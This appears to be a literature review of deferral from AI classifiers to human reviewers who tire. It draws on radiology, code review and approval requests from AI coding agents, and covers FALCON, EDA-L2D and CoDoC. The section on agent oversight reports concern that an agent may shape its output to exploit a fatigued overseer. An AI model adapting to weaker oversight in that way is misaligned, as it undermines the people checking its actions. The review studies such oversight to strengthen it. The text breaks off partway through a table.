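A reviewer with too many cases can also keep up by spending less time on each, which may do harm even in the first hour. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. A radiologist who misses a finding on 4% of films at normal speed would then miss one on 5% at double speed. Reading 100 of 200 films at normal speed would mean 4 misses, plus whatever the classifier misses on the other 100, while reading all 200 at double speed would mean 10. Reading faster therefore reduces the total only if the classifier would miss findings on more than 6% of the films left to it.

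Financial analysts show a similar decline. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which were less accurate when an analyst issued many in a day. But companies tend to report their results at the same time, so forecasts may also be harder on busy days.

Contrary evidence comes from a software company that told its developers to use AI to double their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. By April 2026 each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, yet the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly.

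People didn't necessarily review twice as much code equally well. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84% of changes and may have caught some of the problems people no longer looked for. He and colleagues also warn that counting reverts misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain, so they cannot rule out a drop in quality.

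### Two ways to overload a reviewer

Extra reviews can make the results worse, and it matters whether the reviewer hurries or tires. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right and is equally likely to be right on each. A reviewer with very few cases is right 95% of the time.

Under time pressure, every case in the pile suffers. If the reviewer's accuracy on all n reviewed cases is 0.95 − 0.003n, the expected number of correct decisions is

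80 + n · (0.15 − 0.003n)

With fatigue, later cases don't affect a reviewer's accuracy on earlier ones. If the model's accuracy is 0.80 and the reviewer's accuracy on the kth case is 0.95 − 0.003k, reviewing that case adds 0.15 − 0.003k correct decisions on average, and the total gain is the sum of these.

| Cases reviewed | Correct under time pressure | Correct with fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
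| 10 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| 25 | **81.9** | 82.8 |
| 40 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 80.0 | **83.7** |
| 75 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 79.9 |

A tiring reviewer should stop at the 50th case, when their accuracy has fallen to the model's 80%. A hurried reviewer should get only 25 cases. They are still right 87.5% of the time at that point, but one more case would leave slightly less time for each of the others, and the added errors would cancel the benefit of reviewing it. A manager who checks only whether the hurried reviewer still beats the model would keep adding cases until 50, when review is no more accurate than the model.

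The same loss of accuracy changes the rule for choosing cases when their gains differ. Suppose the next film is the reviewer's 26th. Under fatigue, deferring it is worthwhile only if a fresh reviewer would improve on the classifier by more than 26 × 0.3 = 7.8 points. Under time pressure, the gain must exceed 15.3 points, because the film also lowers accuracy on the 25 already in the pile. The required gain works like the shadow price under a cap, except that it rises with every film, even without a cap.

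If a rule has no penalty for using reviewers' time, it can make results worse even when it defers only films that a fresh reviewer would read more accurately. Suppose that, out of 100 films, a fresh reviewer would raise the chance of a correct reading by 30 percentage points on 30 films and by 5 points on the rest. Under time pressure, sending the best 30 adds 6.3 correct readings on average. Sending 30 more leaves 0.3 fewer correct readings than no review at all, because reviewers have less time for each film.

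The slope of 0.3 points per case is invented, and it is much steeper than the decline among the Norwegian readers, whose sensitivity fell by 6.2 points over 290 cases, or about 0.02 points per case. If accuracy fell at that rate, a reviewer with a 15-point lead over the model could usefully take 375 cases under time pressure or 750 with fatigue, more than many reviewers see in a day. With a 2-point lead, those numbers drop to 50 and 100. So as models improve, a person can usefully review fewer cases, even if the person gets no worse.

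### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software can delete files, install programs or publish code, and many ask a person for permission before risky steps. That person may tire if asked to approve every step, even though this seems the safest setting. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effects of this fatigue.

Turan collected 125 agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set capacity. After that, their reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each request until it reached 20%. Actions that needed approval or blocking counted as dangerous, and they got through if they scored below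 the threshold or the reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse than the best setting at all three capacities, for a slightly different reason than in the arithmetic above. In this simulation, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, while an action that skips review is never caught, so reviewing a dangerous action always makes it more likely to be caught. The harm comes from harmless requests that arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer could see all the requests at once and start with the riskiest, adding low-risk ones at the end would do no harm. But a working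 agent needs each answer before its next step, so its reviewer usually can't reorder the requests.

Turan assumed the fatigue function and did not fit it to people, so the finding that the best setting is below 100% follows largely from that assumption. The exact figure of 64% or 72% depends on one small set of actions labelled by one person. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions. The risk scores were also poor, since avoiding every miss meant sending reviewers nearly all the safe actions as well. A better score would let the system send fewer safe actions, and the best share to send would probably be lower.

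### How people oversee agents in practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and makes no new measurements.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many skimmed the code, trusted the agent's plan to describe what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They said the volume of code was a difficulty, and some felt they had to reread everything after each correction. One developer, however, approved every line when working on a larger system. The interviews do not show how many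 errors the developers missed.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers. Respondents said AI-assisted coding had made review more burdensome because changes were larger, more numerous and sometimes of lower quality. They said this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing were no more likely to find the volume manageable.

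Public records show that humans review AI-written code less often, but the cause is unclear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that about 80% of changes with no trace of AI had a formal review by another person. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so much of it may come from a few very active people whose work gets little review whether or not they use AI. A skipped review is also different from a careless one, and skipping review of a routine change could even be sensible if it left more time for a risky one.

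### Lists of hard, rare or similar cases

Deferral changes which cases reviewers see as well as how many. Software that removes the easy films may reduce a radiologist's reading time by a smaller share than it reduces the number of films. In the English screening data, the median time per case was 36 seconds and the mean was 69, so a minority of slow cases took much of the time. The faster half can average at most 36 seconds, so the slower half averages at least 102. If software took over the faster half, it would save at most about a quarter of the reading time, and a radiologist's hourly total would fall from 52 cases to 35 or fewer. Some of the slow cases probably include short pauses, so the real effect may be smaller. Still, a cap on the number of cases that was right for a normal mix of films can be far too high for a deferred list, and reviewers would then have to hurry, as in the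 arithmetic above. Capping minutes of work instead would avoid this.

Deferred lists also contain a higher proportion of rare findings than ordinary lists. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which 3.21% showed a collapsed lung. When the classifier kept 90% of the films, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was as rare in the test films as in training, about 12 to 15 of every 100 deferred films showed it, compared with 3 in an ordinary list.

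Deferral could make a reviewer better at finding a rare condition, such as a collapsed lung, if that condition is more common among the deferred cases. People often miss targets in visual searches when the targets make up less than about a tenth of what they see, and researchers have found this prevalence effect in airport security and breast screening. A list with more collapsed lungs should reduce the effect. The opposite could happen if the classifier is unsure mainly about harmless cases. For example, a baggage screener who receives almost only harmless pointed objects may get used to clearing them and miss a knife.

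To test the effect of a skewed list, Pesenti and colleagues asked people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies that a deferral method had passed to people into smooth and not smooth. The 226 participants in the analysis saw lists in which either 50% or 90% of the galaxies were of one type. They didn't know the mix and got no feedback. They were right on 75% of the balanced list, but on only 65% and 66% of the two skewed ones. They did worse on the common type, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect. They correctly identified 62% of smooth galaxies when nearly all were smooth, 72% on the balanced list and 79% when smooth ones were rare.

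The researchers suggest this happens because people expect a fair mix, as students do in a multiple-choice test, and start to doubt a correct answer after giving it many times in a row. On the skewed lists, participants who changed their answer after a long run of the same answer were more often wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and switching to the rare answer is more likely to be a mistake on a skewed list anyway. The fall in accuracy on the common type is better evidence that the mix itself affected people's judgement. The overall difference between the lists was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but the difference by type of galaxy was very clear.

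Accuracy did not change from the start to the end of the 150 pictures, so neither practice nor fatigue can explain the result. The result may not apply to radiologists, who know that most findings are rare and would not expect half their films to show a collapsed lung. But they might be misled in a similar way if a new deferral system changed the mix of cases without their knowledge. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be skewed, but they have not yet tested whether this helps.

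## Can a deferral rule adapt to reviewers who tire?

A deferral rule can adapt to a tiring reviewer in simulation, and it gains most when the reviewer's accuracy drops below the classifier's during a session. Two systems from 2026 do this. FALCON counts the cases a reviewer has taken and assumes that accuracy follows a fatigue curve. EDA-L2D uses a record of whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, without assuming a curve. Each improved on ordinary deferral methods by roughly one to five points in most tests, but the simulated reviewers tired much faster than the breast-screening readers in the previous section.

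### Why each deferral affects the next

When reviews are unlimited and the reviewer's accuracy is fixed, the system can decide separately whether to defer each case, but fatigue links these decisions. Suppose a radiologist would read the first film deferred to them with 95% accuracy and the second with 85%. Film A arrives before film B, and the classifier has a 90% chance of reading A correctly and a 60% chance of reading B correctly.

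| Policy | First film | Second film | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer both | 95% | 85% | 1.80 |
| Defer only the first | 95% | 60% | 1.55 |
| Defer only the second | 90% | 95% | 1.85 |

A rule that compares the radiologist with the classifier on each film defers both, because the radiologist is more accurate each time. Leaving the first film to the classifier works better, because reading it tires the radiologist and lowers their accuracy on the second film, where that accuracy matters more.

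A reviewer who is still warming up creates the opposite problem. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time on the first film she reads and 90% on the second, while the classifier has an 85% chance of reading the first film correctly and a 60% chance on the second. Deferring both films gives 1.70 correct readings on average, and deferring only the second gives 1.65. The system should defer the first film even though the classifier would read it better, because reading it prepares the radiologist for the second.

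Let w(ρ) be the reviewer's accuracy after ρ cases, p the classifier's chance of being right on the current case, and V(ρ) the expected number of correct decisions on all later cases. Keeping the case gives p + V(ρ) and deferring it gives w(ρ) + V(ρ + 1), so the system should defer when

w(ρ) − p > V(ρ) − V(ρ + 1)

The left side is the gain from review. The right side is the accuracy lost on later cases because of this review, which acts as a shadow price. In the first example this loss is 10 points, twice the gain on the first film. During a warm-up it is negative, meaning that the review improves accuracy on later cases.

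Calculating V is the hard part, because it depends on which cases will arrive and how the system will handle them. Such problems are called Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and affects the next state. Here the system's requests change how reliable the reviewer is, and Turan calls such a reviewer "endogenous".

### FALCON's fatigue curve

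Zhang and colleagues designed FALCON, the fatigue-aware system whose warm-up-then-decline curve appeared in the previous section, to solve this kind of problem. If accuracy peaks after a cases and has completed half of its decline after b cases, their simulated reviewer's accuracy is

w(ρ) = start + (peak − start) · (ρ / a)² for ρ up to a

w(ρ) = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k · (ρ − b))) for ρ above a

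where k sets how sharp the decline is. One of their example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%, with k = 0.1. In a session of 200 cases, a is 10 and b is 75:

| Cases already taken | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 92.5% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 97.7% |
| 75 | 85% |
| 100 | 72.3% |
| 150 | 70% |

In the simulation, only deferred cases tire the reviewer, and each adds the same amount of fatigue. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases probably tire people more, which matters because deferred cases tend to be hard. The reviewer does not recover until the next session. At any moment, the reviewer is equally likely to be right on every case, so the simulation leaves out the areas of expertise that most deferral methods try to use.

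The simulated decline is much steeper than the decline among the Norwegian screening readers. In the test on CIFAR-100 photographs, each reviewer peaks at 80% to 100% and then falls towards a floor of 40% to 50%. Half of the fall is complete after 50 to 100 cases.

### How FALCON learns within limits

FALCON's state is the current image and the number of cases the reviewer has taken so far. For each image, FALCON either lets the classifier answer or defers to the reviewer, and deferring raises the count by one. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. A network with memory takes in the image and the count and outputs a probability of deferring, along with estimates of future rewards and future deferrals.

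Reinforcement learning trains the network by having it try actions in simulated sessions and making the rewarding ones more likely. The specific method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each update can change the policy. Each session uses a new, randomly drawn fatigue curve, so the policy has to work for many kinds of reviewer.

Training also keeps the share of deferred cases between a lower and an upper limit. To get a coverage of about 40%, for example, Zhang and colleagues set limits of 55% and 65%. Each limit has a multiplier, which works as a penalty in the training objective:

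upper multiplier ← max(0, upper multiplier + α · (share deferred − upper limit))

lower multiplier ← max(0, lower multiplier + α · (lower limit − share deferred))

where α sets the size of each adjustment. If the policy defers 80% of cases, it is 15 points above the upper limit, so the upper multiplier grows and makes deferral less attractive. If it defers only 30%, the lower multiplier grows and makes deferral more attractive. Once the share is back within the limits, both multipliers shrink towards zero.

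The multiplier for the upper limit is a penalty for deferring, which the system finds by trial and error and which reflects how scarce reviewers' time is. The multiplier for the lower limit is a bonus for deferring, and it can send cases to a reviewer who is less accurate than the classifier. A lower limit helps researchers compare methods at a chosen coverage, but a service short of reviewers would normally need only the upper limit.

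The limits apply to the average over many simulated sessions, so a session with many hard cases can still exceed the cap. Changing the cap also requires retraining, as it does for the models that Okati and colleagues trained for a given cap. A service could stop deferring when the reviewer reaches the cap, but the policy would not account for this cutoff and might use up the slots too early.

### What FALCON gains

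Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, including the method of Tailor and colleagues that adapts to new reviewers. These are the areas under the accuracy–coverage curve, out of 100:

| Images | Best rival | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.01 | 74.01 |
| Colon tissue | 83.24 | 84.13 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 63.26 | 64.40 |
| Mouse bone | 84.61 | 86.08 |

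They then tested the systems under three kinds of fatigue on CIFAR-100, where the classifier alone is right 65% of the time. In one version, each system trained on the same fatigue curve it was tested on. In the other, the systems trained on the wide mix of curves and were tested on a new reviewer without further training.

| Reviewer | Best rival, exact curve | FALCON, exact curve | Best rival, mixed curves | FALCON, mixed curves |
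|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 78.78 | 79.58 | 77.25 | 79.70 |
| Tires normally | 73.10 | 76.93 | 71.56 | 76.20 |
| Tires rapidly | 67.36 | 72.36 | 67.49 | 71.68 |

When the reviewer stayed accurate and the systems had trained on that accuracy curve, FALCON led by only 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also report that dividing the work between person and classifier was no better than giving all of it to one of them with this reviewer, but beat both options with a reviewer who tired.

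FALCON can't detect fatigue because it receives no information about whether the reviewer's answers were right. Given the same images, it makes the same decisions for someone who tires quickly as for someone who tires slowly. It does well on unfamiliar curves because one policy happens to work well across the range. Training on the exact curve added at most about 0.7 points.

A simpler rule might achieve much of the gain. Because the simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on the count, a system could look up the average accuracy for that count and defer when it exceeds the classifier's confidence by a fixed margin. The comparison doesn't include such a rule, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues added memory layers to an ordinary deferral method and trained it in the usual way, which raised accuracy when few cases went to the reviewer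 and lowered it when many did.

FALCON's "real-world" test used a simulated reviewer of colon-tissue images, whose performance followed a curve that Cowley and Gale published in 1997. In that curve, the share of correct recalls in reading mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. FALCON again beat the other methods, which shows that the policy works with a curve its designers didn't create. But Cowley and Gale were studying the time of day, so the number of films may not explain the decline.

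### Learning from recent answers

Mou and colleagues avoid choosing a curve. Their system, EDA-L2D ("expert-drift-adapted learning to defer"), keeps the usual comparison but lets the reviewer's accuracy depend on the time t. It defers when

P_t(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

This rule has no V term because EDA-L2D assumes that the reviewer's accuracy changes independently of what the system does. The simulated reviewers' accuracy likewise depends on the position in the session, and sending them fewer cases doesn't keep them fresh. EDA-L2D can therefore stop relying on a tired radiologist, but it can't learn to save a radiologist for harder films later in the day.

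The system comes in two versions, both trained with the softmax loss. One has a separate "defer" score for every position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps and also receives the most recent known result of whether the reviewer was right. In use, that result exists only for deferred cases, so between deferrals the network keeps using the last one. During training, it sees the result for every case.

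To find realistic patterns of decline, Mou and colleagues looked at 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs in a row. Only 18 (0.7%) became more than 10 points less accurate from the first half to the second, and nine of those passed the attention checks. Mou and colleagues picked three of the 18 and simulated reviewers with the same accuracy curves over sessions of 50 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary method in the table does not account for time.

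| Worker | Change in accuracy | Ordinary method | EDA-L2D, recurrent | Same, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a sharp fall | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | Brief fall to about 15%, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | Late decline, then partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The gains were 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Most of each gain remained when the network received no feedback, because it had learned in training when the reviewer tends to be unreliable. The version with a score for each position did about as well as the recurrent one. These results describe workers chosen for their unusual decline, and a system would have much less to adapt to with most of the 2,571 workers.

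Mou and colleagues also replayed each worker's 200 real answers in their original order. Unlike the simulated mistakes, real ones depend partly on how hard an image is. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from zero with so few answers. The accuracy curves used in training came from these same 200 answers, so the replay shows that the method works with realistic mistakes, but not whether a worker's accuracy would decline at the same point in the next session.

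### What feedback adds

Feedback helps more when the reviewer departs from the learned pattern. In another test, the reviewer's accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five images. Feedback then added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers, compared with 0.36, 0.03 and 0.05 without the drop. Even with feedback, EDA-L2D's lead over the ordinary method shrank during the drop. For worker 1004, it fell from 2.2 points to 0.7.

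Adapting to fatigue is difficult partly because a single answer is weak evidence of whether a reviewer is tired. Suppose a radiologist is right 90% of the time when rested and 75% when tired. A correct reading is then only 1.2 times as likely when the radiologist is rested as when they are tired. If the radiologist is rested, it takes about 32 readings on average before the evidence favours "rested" by ten to one, and by then a good part of the session is over.

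Late feedback was worse than unreliable feedback. For worker 454, getting the results only once every ten images cut the benefit of feedback from 0.36 points to 0.15, while reversing 30% of the results at random cut it only to 0.27. This is a problem for radiology, where the true diagnosis may arrive months later. In practice, a hospital would have to rely on the learned time pattern alone or judge its radiologists by something quicker but less reliable, such as a colleague's second reading.

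The learned pattern can also fail when a session runs longer than those in training. Mou and colleagues added ten images to the usual 50 and changed the reviewer's accuracy on the extra ones. When worker 54's accuracy on them was 10 points lower than at the end of training, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary method. The version with separate scores reused its last score for the extra images and stayed ahead of the ordinary method in every such test, so it is the safer choice for a shift that may run over.

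### The chest X-ray test

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 images. They took the pattern of decline from Vosshenrich and others (2021), who had compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiologists in training with the final versions. The similarity between the two versions fell over each working day, with a partial recovery around midday that was smaller late in the week. Mou and colleagues converted this pattern into accuracies between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range across three CheXpert radiologists.

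At that scale, the changes were too small to affect deferral decisions over the week. Mou and colleagues therefore doubled the differences between days and multiplied those within each day by six, or by three for emergency-department reports. The simulated radiologist's accuracy then ranged from 50% to 100%.

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen film with a given finding gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Average AUROC over 14 findings rose from 0.792 with the ordinary method to 0.836 with the recurrent version. On the emergency pattern, it rose from 0.774 to 0.806. The gains were largest where the classifier was weak. For fractures, AUROC rose from 0.736 to 0.806.

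Mou and colleagues call the exaggerated pattern a stress test. The result before exaggeration may be more useful to a hospital, since it suggests that an ordinary deferral rule would do about as well as an adaptive one if the hospital's radiologists varied in accuracy no more than in the original pattern. The reason, according to their theory, is that without a cap, adapting to the time helps only if the reviewer's accuracy on some cases crosses the classifier's. A radiologist who tires but stays more accurate than the classifier should therefore keep reading the same films.

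With a cap on deferrals, smaller changes in the reviewer's accuracy matter too. If the radiologist can read only one of two similar films, and would improve on the classifier by 15 points in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, the system should send the morning film. EDA-L2D has no cap in its objective, so it doesn't learn to make this choice.

### Caps and recovery

The two systems need different information, and neither covers everything a service would want.

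| | FALCON | EDA-L2D |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for training | A plausible range of fatigue curves | A reviewer's answers over time, with the truth, or a simulation of them |
| Information used while running | Number of cases sent so far | Time pattern and results on deferred cases |
| Effect of a deferral on later accuracy | Included | Not included |
| Limit on reviews | Average share, set in training | None |
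| Recovery during a session | Not included | Through the learned pattern or results on deferred cases |

A service with no record of its reviewers' accuracy could use FALCON if the curves it assumes are roughly right. EDA-L2D suits a service with long records and reviewers who follow a regular routine, and it can also represent a reviewer who improves with practice. In a test with simulated reviewers on the hate-speech tweets that Okati and colleagues also used, its recurrent version gained 0.9 points with a reviewer who improved and 1.3 to 1.4 points with two who eventually got worse.

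Both methods have trouble accounting for recovery. FALCON's count never falls during a session, so it treats a radiologist who has just taken an hour for lunch as no less tired than before. EDA-L2D can anticipate a lunch break that happens at the same time every day. But if it has almost stopped deferring to someone who then takes an unexpected break, it gets few new results that could show the improvement. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether the person has recovered.

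Older research on scheduling human operators includes rest in its models. In *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018), an operator's load rises during work and falls during idle time, and performance suffers when the load is too high or too low. A deferral system could track this load from the times at which someone works and rests, without checking any answers. Letting the classifier read a film would then have the added benefit of giving the radiologist time to recover.

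The system could also make the case wait. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) studies a worker whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been, and releases a new task only when the worker's state is below a fixed threshold. The paper proves that no other rule can sustain a higher arrival rate without the queue growing endlessly. The result concerns speed, not accuracy, but it suggests that when a radiologist is tired, a film that isn't urgent could wait until they have rested instead of going to the classifier.

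### Reviewers who change and come back

Reviewers on a rota also leave and return with different levels of accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* handles this with a system that learns as it runs. For each case, the system chooses the classifier or one of the reviewers on shift, and gets feedback only on whether the one it chose was right.

The system sometimes chooses at random among the options, which also lets it detect when a reviewer has recovered. In the experiments, the chance of a random choice started at 50% and then fell as 10/√t, where t is the number of cases so far, reaching 10% at the 10,000th case and about 3% at the 100,000th. The system made about 6,100 random choices over the whole run, which is a lot if reviewers' time is scarce. Because the rate declines, the system also checks least often late in the run, even if reviewers are still changing.

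In general, the paper's bound on regret grows as T^(2/3) over T cases, so it rises about a hundredfold when the number of cases rises a thousandfold. Regret is measured against the best single rule for the whole run, so low regret doesn't guarantee that the system adapts to a tiring reviewer unless the input for each case includes something that tracks the fatigue, such as the hour.

One experiment used 100,000 news articles on four subjects. Each of three simulated experts knew two subjects and guessed on the others, and their specialities and availability changed gradually. The system kept sending articles to experts who were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose during the run. A test based on real people's image labels, with extra errors added, reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a rule that sent uncertain images to a random expert. That test kept the experts' accuracy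 fixed, so it did not measure whether the system can adapt to fatigue.

The random checks are unnecessary in some forecasting problems. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses past records to learn how experts' forecasts move together. After consulting one expert, the system also updates its estimates for the others, including absent experts, so their estimates are up to date when they return. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, seeing one removes 36% of the variance in the estimate of the other. On three real datasets, this method had a lower average cost than eight alternatives.

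Adapting a deferral rule is easier in forecasting than in reading X-rays, for two reasons. The true value soon becomes known, whoever made the forecast. Experts' errors also share common causes, such as a sudden change in demand, whereas one radiologist's fatigue is little evidence of a colleague's.

### Monitoring and loss of oversight

Systems that adapt to individual reviewers differ in how much information they collect about them. FALCON needs only a count, which most worklists already keep. EDA-L2D needs a running record of each person's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and say the records should be used only for deferral decisions. Using them to appraise reviewers would also be misleading, for the reason Alves and colleagues gave.

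Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for signs of fatigue in people who oversee AI agents. Systems could track whether a person's approval rate changes as they tire, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues would also check whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the person tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weaker oversight. This check still depends on measuring the person's fatigue.

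They also list measures that don't depend on the person's judgement at the time, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, audits and "canaries" (planted test cases). Breaks and rotation apply to everyone, so they require no records on individuals. Because a single answer shows little about fatigue, a fixed break after a set number of cases may also be more reliable than trying to detect when someone gets tired.

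Handing a tired reviewer's cases to the classifier also reduces human oversight. Suppose a system normally defers 40 of every 100 films but cuts this to 10 when it estimates that the radiologist is tired, so 30 more films get no human reading. If a new scanner has made the classifier unreliable, radiologists see fewer of its mistakes, and the system gets less feedback that could reveal the problem. Mou and colleagues recommend that reviewers remain able to override the system. That protects against a wrong estimate of fatigue, but a tired reviewer may not notice how much their accuracy has dropped, so a rested colleague would be a better person to decide whether to override.

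The effect of workload on reviewers could build up over months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee AI systems under heavy load may gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need for the task. Reviewers who get fewer cases could also lose skill through lack of practice. A radiologist who reads fewer difficult films may get worse at them, and a system that learns from the radiologist's results would then defer even fewer. Neither FALCON nor EDA-L2D tests for this, because their simulated reviewers don't lose skill when they get less work.

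## Does deferral work with real reviewers?

Deferral to people has worked in a short online experiment. In a large screening trial, radiologists who used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading did 44% fewer readings, with no rise in missed cancers. Neither study compared modelling the reviewer with using a plain threshold on the AI's confidence.

### What simulated reviewers leave out

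Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on simulated reviewers. Alves and colleagues point out that large public datasets with several people's answers are scarce, so researchers usually take a dataset with correct labels and add mistakes. Mistakes added this way depend on one feature of the case or on none. For example, Mozannar and Sontag's simulated reviewer is perfect on some kinds of object and guesses on the rest. Alves and colleagues' simulated fraud analysts make more varied mistakes.

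Simulating reviewers with random mistakes can make deferral look better than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the easy half of cases and 65% of the hard half, or 80% overall. A simulated reviewer made by flipping a fifth of the correct labels at random is right on 80% of each half, so deferring the hard half raises overall accuracy to 87.5%. A real reviewer with the same 80% average might be right on 92% of the easy half and 68% of the hard half. Deferring the hard half to that person raises overall accuracy to only 81.5%, which is a fifth of the gain with the simulated reviewer.

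A program standing in for a reviewer also doesn't respond to the reason it received a case. A radiologist who knows that software found a film doubtful may look at it for longer, or call the patient back more readily. Effort can also vary with the hour and the length of the list. Mou and colleagues remark that most deferral methods ignore this "messiness" and could just as well defer to another piece of software. Their replay of online workers' real answers includes realistic mistakes, but no system was choosing the workers' images when they gave those answers.

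### People who receive cases from an AI

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) gave people distorted photographs selected by a learned rule and asked them to name the object in each, choosing from 16 kinds such as dogs and trucks. One network learned to name the object. A second learned from the answers of 145 online workers to predict whether a person would name it correctly. The AI sent a photograph to a person when the second network was more confident than the first. The rule therefore modelled the mistakes of a typical worker and used no information about the individual who would receive the photograph.

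The 196 participants in the analysis each labelled 20 photographs. One group received photographs that they knew the AI had deferred. Another received photographs from the same pool but was not told about the AI. A control group received photographs picked at random from the test set.

| Who labelled which photographs | Share right |
|---|---|
| Control group, random photographs | 67.1% |
| Participants who knew about the AI, photographs it passed on | 84.5% |
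| Participants who didn't know, photographs it passed on | 83.7% |
| AI, photographs it passed on | 60% |
| AI, all test photographs | 75.8% |
| AI and participants together | 80.0% |

These figures imply that the AI passed only about a sixth of the photographs to people. With people reviewing those, the combination was more accurate than either the AI or the people alone. The rule had no limit on how many cases it could pass to people, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would choose if they could take fewer.

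The AI picked photographs that people find easier, so the rise in accuracy from 67.1% to 84.5% doesn't mean that delegation made people better at the task. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the rise to greater confidence. Participants who got the AI's selection rated their own ability at about 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.6 in the control group. But they gave these ratings after labelling the photographs, and an easier set would raise both confidence and accuracy.

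The comparison between people who knew about the AI and people who didn't is cleaner, because both groups came from the same pool. Those who knew did 0.8 points better. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 5 points better, so a large effect is unlikely. This gives some reassurance about studies that ignore whether reviewers know about the AI. But the participants spent only about ten minutes on everyday objects, and a radiologist who reads deferred films all week may react differently.

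No group received photographs chosen only by the AI's own uncertainty. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* reports another set of experiments, in which the best arrangement was for the AI to pass on the images it was uncertain about. When people chose which images to give to the AI, they improved on their own results but did not beat the AI working alone. They often misjudged which images were hard, so they kept some that they should have handed over.

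### Deferral tested on past medical readings

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system for clinics that can't alter the AI they have bought. CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score for each image. To train it, a clinic needs past cases with the score, the clinicians' opinion and a confirmed diagnosis.

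For each range of scores, CoDoC estimates how deferring would change sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the AI would clear every woman in some narrow range. The women radiologists would recall from this range make up 4% of all women with cancer and 1% of all healthy women, so deferring raises sensitivity by 4 points and lowers specificity by 1. CoDoC defers if the clinic weights the two equally, but leaves the cases to the AI if specificity counts nine times as much, because the loss then outweighs the gain. Few cancers fall in any narrow range, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

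The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In England, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
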